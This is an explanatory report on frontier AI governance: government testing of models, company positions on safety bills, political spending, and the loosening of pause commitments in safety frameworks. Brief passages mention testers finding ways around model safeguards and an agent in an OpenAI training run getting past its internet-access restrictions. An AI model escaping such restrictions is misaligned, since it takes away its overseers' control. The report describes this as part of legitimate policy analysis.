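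Finally, it matters whether the testers' findings changed anything. One documented case is ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, and CAISI's testers later found two security flaws in the released product. Together, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session under some conditions. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report.

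AISI's work may have had a broader effect on companies' safeguards. Its testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards, but several hours for a model one generation later, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement and says the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. It doesn't separate the institute's contribution from what the companies would have done anyway.

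Fixing a flaw in a day takes a company little work, and OpenAI had every reason to do it. An institute's influence is easier to see when its advice is expensive to follow, for example when it finds a problem that would take two months to fix and the company wants to launch next week. AISI can't force a delay, and NIST has claimed no such power for CAISI. If a company postponed a profitable release because of an institute's findings and let the institute publish them, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the agreements signed so far.

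## Do companies support the safety laws they call for?

AI companies support regulation in general more readily than the bills that would regulate them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the best-known state safety bill. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law, and in September 2026 OpenAI reportedly backed a federal bill that would bind it.

### Positions on particular bills

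California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, is a milder transparency act, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Three state bills followed in 2026: California's SB 813 on independent verification of AI developers and AB 1405 on AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 on frontier safety. Federal pre-emption is when a national law overrides state laws.

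A dash means that no position is listed, not that the company was neutral.

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought changes; signed the Code of Practice | Signed the Code | Sought changes; signed the Code | Declined to sign the Code | Signed only the Code's safety and security chapter |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk supported it |
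| California SB 53 (2025) | No formal stance; asked for alignment with federal rules | Endorsed | Trade groups that represent it opposed | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed it once signed | Criticized an early version; welcomed it once signed | — | — | — |
| Federal pre-emption | Asked for it | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state laws; would accept pre-emption by a federal transparency standard | Asked for it | Funds committees that fight state bills | — |
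| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois SB 315 (2026) | — | — | — | — | — |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | Reported to back it | — | — | — | — |

Federal lobbying disclosures fill few of these gaps. They show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and they list bills lobbyists worked on, but a company doesn't have to state which side it took.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

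In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing. A month later, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had sought changes to the EU AI Act. In a September 2022 white paper, the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that brings strict duties. TIME found that several changes OpenAI proposed appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved.

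These two positions are compatible, because Altman wanted licences only above some threshold of capability, and GPT-3 was an old model by the time he testified. But the request for stricter rules was made in public, while the request for looser ones became known only because journalists obtained the paper.

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose Wiener's bill, SB 1047. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Wiener replied that moving away would make no difference, since the bill covered any company doing business in the state. He also noted that Kwon hadn't criticized any specific provision. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had endorsed three U.S. Senate bills on AI standards, research computing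 and education, none of which would have imposed a binding safety duty on the company.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That year Altman also warned lawmakers against mandatory government approval. Both positions were far from support for licensing. If OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 only because a state was writing the rules, Altman would have had no reason to oppose federal approval too.

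OpenAI's position then moved back towards binding rules. In 2026 it published a proposal for federal governance of frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal spelled out pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules. Within a week it was backing the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites Politico.

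Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that bill on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Breaking its provisions on emergency orders against dangerous models would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

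The bill would also give OpenAI what it had wanted since 2025 by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". OpenAI's support could therefore reflect a sincere preference for one national standard, a wish to replace three state laws with a federal one that it had some chance to shape, or both. Either way, this endorsement is more substantial than those of 2024, because this bill would burden the company.

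### Anthropic from SB 1047 to a federal regime

Anthropic's first formal position on SB 1047, in July 2024, was "support if amended". The company objected to letting the state penalize companies for their safety practices before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. It wanted the law to focus on companies whose inadequate precautions led to a catastrophe.

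Wiener accepted several of these changes in August, dropping the agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though people sometimes remember the letter as an endorsement.

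Anthropic may have had drafting objections that the amendments largely met. Less generously, it may have used the promise of support to get a weaker bill, then given only part of that support. Both could be true, because the amendments reduced what the state could do to Anthropic and also addressed a reasonable worry that officials would dictate safety methods nobody yet understood well.

Anthropic later took firmer positions. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws for ten years. He preferred a federal transparency standard and accepted that it could override state laws once it existed. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would rather have federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

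Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 helped the bill, since other large developers were silent or working against it through trade groups. The endorsement also committed Anthropic to little new work. It already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so most of the new burden fell on companies that disclosed less.

The RAISE Act got less support at first. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the revised law in December and again asked for federal legislation.

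In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's governance proposal, Anthropic went further than transparency and published a framework for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This is much closer to the federal approval that Altman had called disastrous a year earlier. The regime would be expensive for Anthropic if Congress enacted it, but the company can call for it at no expense until a bill contains it.

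### Whose money is in the campaigns?

Companies and their executives also influence legislation by spending money on elections, including through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Published totals often combine companies' money with individuals' money. For example, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors together, so readers can learn little from it about any one company.

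| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Personal, according to donor lists |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each | Personal |
| Meta | Two state-level committees | $20 million and $45 million announced | Company |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million in two gifts | Company; not for use on elections |
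| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC network | $1 million | Personal |

#### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules. The group took in $75.98 million up to 14 October 2026, according to the summary of the group's federal filing in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The donor lists in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) show that four people gave $75 million, or about 99% of that.

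Some counts treat personal gifts as corporate. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $50 million as corporate contributions from the technology industry, although the trackers list Andreessen and Horowitz as individuals. Citation Needed's company totals include executives' personal gifts, which makes $25 million from the Brockmans look like a gift from OpenAI.

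The group says it has raised more money than its filings show. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of that total may have been pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Adding the lead committee's spending to that of the committees it funds would count some dollars twice. The lead committee had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of this went to other committees, which then spent it on campaigns. In late November, Citation Needed counted $37.3 million spent directly for or against candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the group's spending at $54 million or more, presumably on a broader measure.

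The Brockmans had been expected to give twice as much. In February, Leading the Future said they would give a second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but they never did. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction". NDTV Profit connects his withdrawal to staff anger over a New York primary that June. That may explain why he decided to stop, but the payment was already overdue by the end of March.

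OpenAI said in June that no outside political group represented its views. Brockman, its president, said he had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and didn't agree with all of its spending. Stan also reports that in July some OpenAI staff promised more than $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, a competing super PAC. The $25 million from Brockman and his wife is evidence of what one of OpenAI's most powerful people wanted, or was at least prepared to pay for, but it would be unfair to treat Leading the Future's position as OpenAI's.

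#### Anthropic's side

Public First Action is a nonprofit that favours stricter oversight and has its own network of super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. The company stipulated that the money can't be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The restriction has less effect than it appears to. If Public First Action would have spent $40 million on research and advocacy anyway, Anthropic's gift frees $40 million from other donors for campaigns. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because the group doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the group for not disclosing them.

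Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic. This looks like a mistake. The group announced the $80 million on 30 June, three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, so Anthropic's share was then about a quarter.

Anthropic's staff gave to elections more directly. Amodei's $1 million was his own money, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that much of the $3.4 million raised by one of the affiliated super PACs came from Anthropic executives and employees. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Citation Needed finds that the super PACs reported spending $23.3 million for or against candidates, so Public First is the only source for most of its figure.

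#### The race against the RAISE Act's author

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent $8.2 million opposing him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Leading the Future's strategists accused Bores of promoting "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country. OpenAI had publicly welcomed the law he wrote. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill would probably pay more attention to the $8.2 million than to OpenAI's statement, even though OpenAI didn't supply the money.

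#### Meta's committees

Meta's political spending is easier to attribute because the company set up the committees itself. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reports that Meta said it was putting "tens of millions" into the American Technology Excellence Project to oppose state bills it considered poorly crafted. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), citing Politico, gives planned spending of $45 million for that committee and $20 million for a California one.

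Those were plans, and actual spending may differ. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* records $2.8 million received and $1.4 million spent by another committee linked to Meta. Some of that money may have come from the larger committees, so adding it to the $65 million could count it twice.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

In July 2026, AI companies endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with a request to government about the pace of AI development. Endorsing the letter doesn't commit a company to lobbying for that request, so a company's support is best judged by what it has done since.

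Anthropic has been the most specific. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to help leading developers agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and to grant antitrust waivers so that rivals could legally coordinate. He also ranked possible agreements with countries such as China by difficulty, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses as the easiest to a general limit on the speed of development as the hardest.

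Altman agreed that slower progress would be worth it and welcomed a federal framework for safety standards. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. This is a stronger statement than only appealing to government, because he gave up a convenient excuse for delay.

Google DeepMind's Hassabis published an essay in July proposing an American standards body similar to the one that supervises stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Musk proposed that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. He listed Meta among the companies that should take part, but this does not show that Meta has agreed to do so.

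Testing could delay a release if a model failed, but neither these testing proposals nor the FRONTIER Act limits how fast companies can develop AI. The Act covers disclosure, assessment and emergencies, so OpenAI can support it without advancing a request to slow frontier development as a whole.

Some supporters of regulation don't want these companies to design it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country set the rules under an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest in objecting, but Cohere would have to follow limits that its larger competitors had negotiated.

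### When opposition is evidence of insincerity

A company can want regulation and still reject a badly written bill. Labour and civil-society groups joined industry groups in opposing the draft federal package that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Their opposition doesn't prove that unions want AI unregulated.

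Repeated opposition is more informative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sincere supporter of regulation would oppose 40% of safety bills over their details, while an insincere one would oppose 80%. Starting from even odds, one opposed bill lowers the probability of sincerity to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 33%

and three lower it to

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.8³) ≈ 11%.

The second figure holds only if the company had an independent reason each time. If it opposed three state bills because it wanted a federal law, all three decisions reflect the same opinion, and the estimate should stay much closer to 33%.

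If a company objects to how a bill is drafted, it should be able to say which words it would change, and it should become more supportive when legislators change them. Anthropic did this on SB 1047, while OpenAI, by Wiener's account, did not. The content of the amendments also matters, since a company can propose many edits that would leave nothing in the bill enforceable.

When a company opposes a state bill on the grounds that it wants national rules, that claim can be tested once Congress has a bill of similar strength. If the claim is true, the company should support the federal bill and lobby for it about as hard as it fought the state one. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act counts in its favour. But supporting federal rules is a smaller concession in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because several states now have laws that a federal act could displace. OpenAI's response to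 a federal bill that left those laws in place would be better evidence of its motives.

A company that campaigns against state laws now and asks for a federal one later may end up with neither because, as NDTV Profit points out, a determined opponent can block federal legislation far more easily than supporters can pass it. Anthropic's position in 2025 was that states could act until a federal standard existed, which avoids this problem. OpenAI's proposal that year would have replaced state laws with a voluntary arrangement.

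It also helps to ask which companies a law would burden. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, which fit poorly with Meta's practice of releasing its weights for anyone to download, so Meta's opposition may reflect its business model more than its attitude to safety. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may also reflect an advantage over companies that had published less. Support for the FRONTIER Act is harder to explain as an attack on small competitors. The act would cover only companies that invest heavily in AI research, surely including OpenAI, and one supporter, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it would apply only to a "handful of companies".

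Private lobbying is often better evidence of a company's preferences than a public letter, because the company isn't writing to impress an audience. In its Brussels white paper, OpenAI asked for lighter duties on systems like its own under the one major AI law then close to passing. This revealed more about OpenAI's preferences than another speech in favour of regulation would have, though it didn't show that Altman was lying to the Senate.

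## Is changing a safety commitment the same as breaking it?

A company breaks a safety commitment when it acts against the wording in force at the time. If it changes the wording first, it hasn't broken the commitment, but the public still loses the assurance. AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can amend them without a legislature's approval. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each loosened what they had said about stopping or holding back dangerous models.

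Anthropic is the most useful case because its original promise was unusually explicit and it explained at length why it withdrew it.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it promises now

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the required level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the promise in the same way. In version 2.0, a year later, Anthropic made the thresholds more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

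Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause training or hold the model back | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | A required standard for each level of danger | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
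| Goals for safety work | No roadmap required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Mostly model by model | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input on the company's assessments | A published review, if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information |

Anthropic used "highly capable" to mean a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. It still promises to delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a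 model has strong safeguards, and its own safeguards are worse.

Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are within a few months of each other and at least one is careless, because one close rival cancels the first promise and one careless rival cancels the second.

The old policy also had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, so it had never promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. But stopping was the default, and Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception to continue. Under version 3.0, it continues unless one of two rather demanding conditions applies.

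The additions have some value. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, it has to explain this in a Risk Report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board, have to approve. Anthropic also says it met one of the Roadmap's goals early. In February, it set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that could get past its safeguards at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. Anthropic graded this itself, but it has kept the original wording and date online, so readers can check that it didn't lower the target.

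Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes the changes up to May, none of which restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as it always could. Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

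### Would a pause by one company reduce the risk?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

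A small calculation shows what has to be true for this to work. The numbers are made up. Suppose three companies are at the frontier, and in a given year the careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other two have a 3% chance each. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 6.9%

If the careful company stops, the total falls to

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 5.9%

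So a unilateral pause reduces the risk unless it makes the other companies dangerous enough to cancel the benefit. In this example, each rival's risk would have to rise from 3% to about 3.5%.

That isn't a large increase, and Anthropic has described how it could happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If Anthropic's example has this much influence, losing it could easily add half a percentage point.

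But the old commitment applied only when Anthropic couldn't make its own model adequately safe, and a company in that position would pose more than a 1% risk. If its risk were also 3%, stopping would reduce the total from 8.7% to 5.9%. Each rival's risk would then have to rise from 3% to about 4.5% to cancel the benefit. The argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore weakest in the situation where Anthropic had promised to pause.

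Changing a commitment can also affect other companies' promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. He asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. This is the same collective action problem that Anthropic faces, since each company can cite the others as its reason for not stopping. Anthropic's answer is that regulation should bind them all, and that its two conditional promises help in the meantime. A promise of the form "we will if you will" can solve this kind of problem, but only if each company can tell what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether its conditions apply.

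#### The value of a promise that can be withdrawn

A promise can be useful even if its maker can withdraw it. Anthropic considers the pressure that its old policy put on its own staff a success. Staff had to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards before the company could release a model that needed them, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in place. The pressure could work even if nobody believed Anthropic would have held the model back forever, because managers had a deadline they would have been embarrassed to miss.

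A promise that a company can amend is much less useful as insurance, because the company has the most reason to amend it when stopping would be most expensive. Anyone who opposed a safety law because Anthropic had already promised to stop was relying on a protection that Anthropic's board could remove.

### Similar changes at other companies

OpenAI added a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would keep developing only those at "high" or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder notes that overall risk must not increase. OpenAI must also rigorously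 confirm that the rival has released such a model, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI has to announce when it uses the exception, so outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped. They would still depend on OpenAI to assess whether the overall risk had gone up.

In the same update, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk, and added reports on how well its safeguards work. But it stopped tracking persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The first version had set the "critical" threshold for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't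 fit its new definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI is still responsible for persuasive AI even though society also has to respond to it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, and it is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code have to assess. A company can therefore drop a subject from its voluntary framework and still have to deal with it elsewhere.

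Much of the change in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is in one verb. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said it *would* pause development or deployment, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said its response *may* involve a pause. It also said its adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because it had promised more to begin with.

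Meta's February 2025 framework contains a fairly clear pause commitment. Meta would stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that Meta couldn't reduce, and wouldn't release one with "high" risk. But a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not count, so the definition works rather like a competitor clause. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index later described all four companies' changes to their pause commitments as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

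### xAI's missed deadline

A missed deadline is easier to judge than a revision. When xAI signed the Seoul commitments, it committed to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month it published an eight-page draft, which applied to models it wasn't yet developing, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, put the deadline at 10 May.

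xAI published neither a revised framework nor an explanation by the deadline. On 9 July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months late.

xAI clearly failed to keep its promise on time, and no argument about competitors or the meaning of "adequate" is needed to establish that. It did eventually publish the document, though, while Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment was on the record from the first day and has lasted. In this sense a late company can do less damage than a punctual one that revises. If xAI had announced in April that it needed until August and said why, the delay would have been a revision too, and a much more forgivable one.

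Anthropic has both broken and changed the same commitment. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a round of safety evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. Its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. The three-day delay hardly matters, but a reader who compared only the new policy with later conduct would not learn that the company had missed the old deadline.

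### The pauses of 2026

While the written promises to pause were getting weaker, companies began to pause in practice.

| What the company stopped | When | How long | Did a published commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment | Summer, announced 18 August | Two weeks | Possibly |
| OpenAI: its largest planned frontier training run | Summer | Until 28 August | Possibly |
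| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Summer, announced 31 August | Several weeks | No specific requirement |
| OpenAI: other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Late September | Open-ended | No specific requirement |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | No |
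| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Open-ended | No |

OpenAI's August pauses come closest to fulfilling a pause commitment. In its 2025 framework, the company said that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "preliminary evidence" that its upcoming model Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. Preliminary evidence may not have been enough to trigger the commitment, in which case OpenAI paused earlier than it had to.

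The pause had some practical effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and cyber-related research projects stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs that takes roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. To know whether OpenAI kept its commitment, an outsider would need to see which safeguards it had specified for a Critical model before development resumed.

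The late-September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced it after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, so only OpenAI can say when the condition is met. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month because its own researchers had raised concerns.

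On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted this, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model.

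Anthropic says it used the time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were, one could read that number as a sign of diligence or of how much was wrong before. Amodei says other companies are finding problems on the same scale.

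Outsiders can't confirm most of this. They can't see whether a training run has started, and a company could describe an ordinary scheduling problem as a safety pause. A halted release is easier to check because customers would notice a new model, but the check still depends on what counts as a release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept updating its most capable models in recent months. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that or doesn't cover every kind of release.

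In February, Anthropic warned that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, yet in November it delayed by itself. The two positions are compatible if the delay is short enough. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since only a few months often separate the leading American companies, but Anthropic will probably still be among them afterward. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The delay shows at least that a leading company can slow down without waiting for the others. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

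The same announcement included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, so Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of that. This follows the division between company plans and industry recommendations that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0.

### How to judge a revision

To help distinguish a reasonable correction from an attempt to escape the commitment, readers can check whether the company gave notice, kept the old text available, explained the change, and made it before the commitment began to bind.

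Companies usually give very little notice before changing a safety commitment. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object first. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. Giving a month's notice would burden a company very little unless it needed the change urgently, and then the public would have good reason to ask why.

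Anthropic does better at keeping its old text available. Its policy page links to every version since 2023. It also published marked copies showing the changes for several small revisions, but its list of versions in May 2026 included no marked copy for version 3.0, by far the largest change. A marked copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could easily have listed the commitments it removed in a short table.

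When a company gives a reason for changing a commitment, it helps to ask whether that reason was already true when it made the promise. Anthropic had competitors in 2023, and the collective action problem was already known. Anthropic could reply that competition had become much fiercer and that governments had done less than it hoped. That would be a real change, but Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers carried on, had "not yet arisen".

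The timing of a change is usually the most revealing detail. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand. The change may well have been sensible, since determined insiders are very hard to stop. But eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it applied that standard.

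Version 3.0 is a less clear case. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its existing threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic was therefore revising a commitment that did not yet bind it but might fairly soon.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the new version's threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, had already been crossed. That was less than five months after version 3.0 took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a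 factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then.

On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It disclosed this in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The policy then in force called for extensive logging of AI development, more security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and reports subject to outside review, but it didn't require a pause.

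This doesn't prove that the old policy would have forced Anthropic to stop in November. The old thresholds were different, and the company might have had the required safeguards ready. But the old policy would have required it to show that they were ready before continuing, or to publicly invoke its exception.

METR's review counts in favour of the new approach. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report and other confidential data. METR then published a partly unfavourable judgement, though Anthropic could redact non-public information from it. The public learned more about how close Anthropic was to its threshold than it would have from a system card alone.

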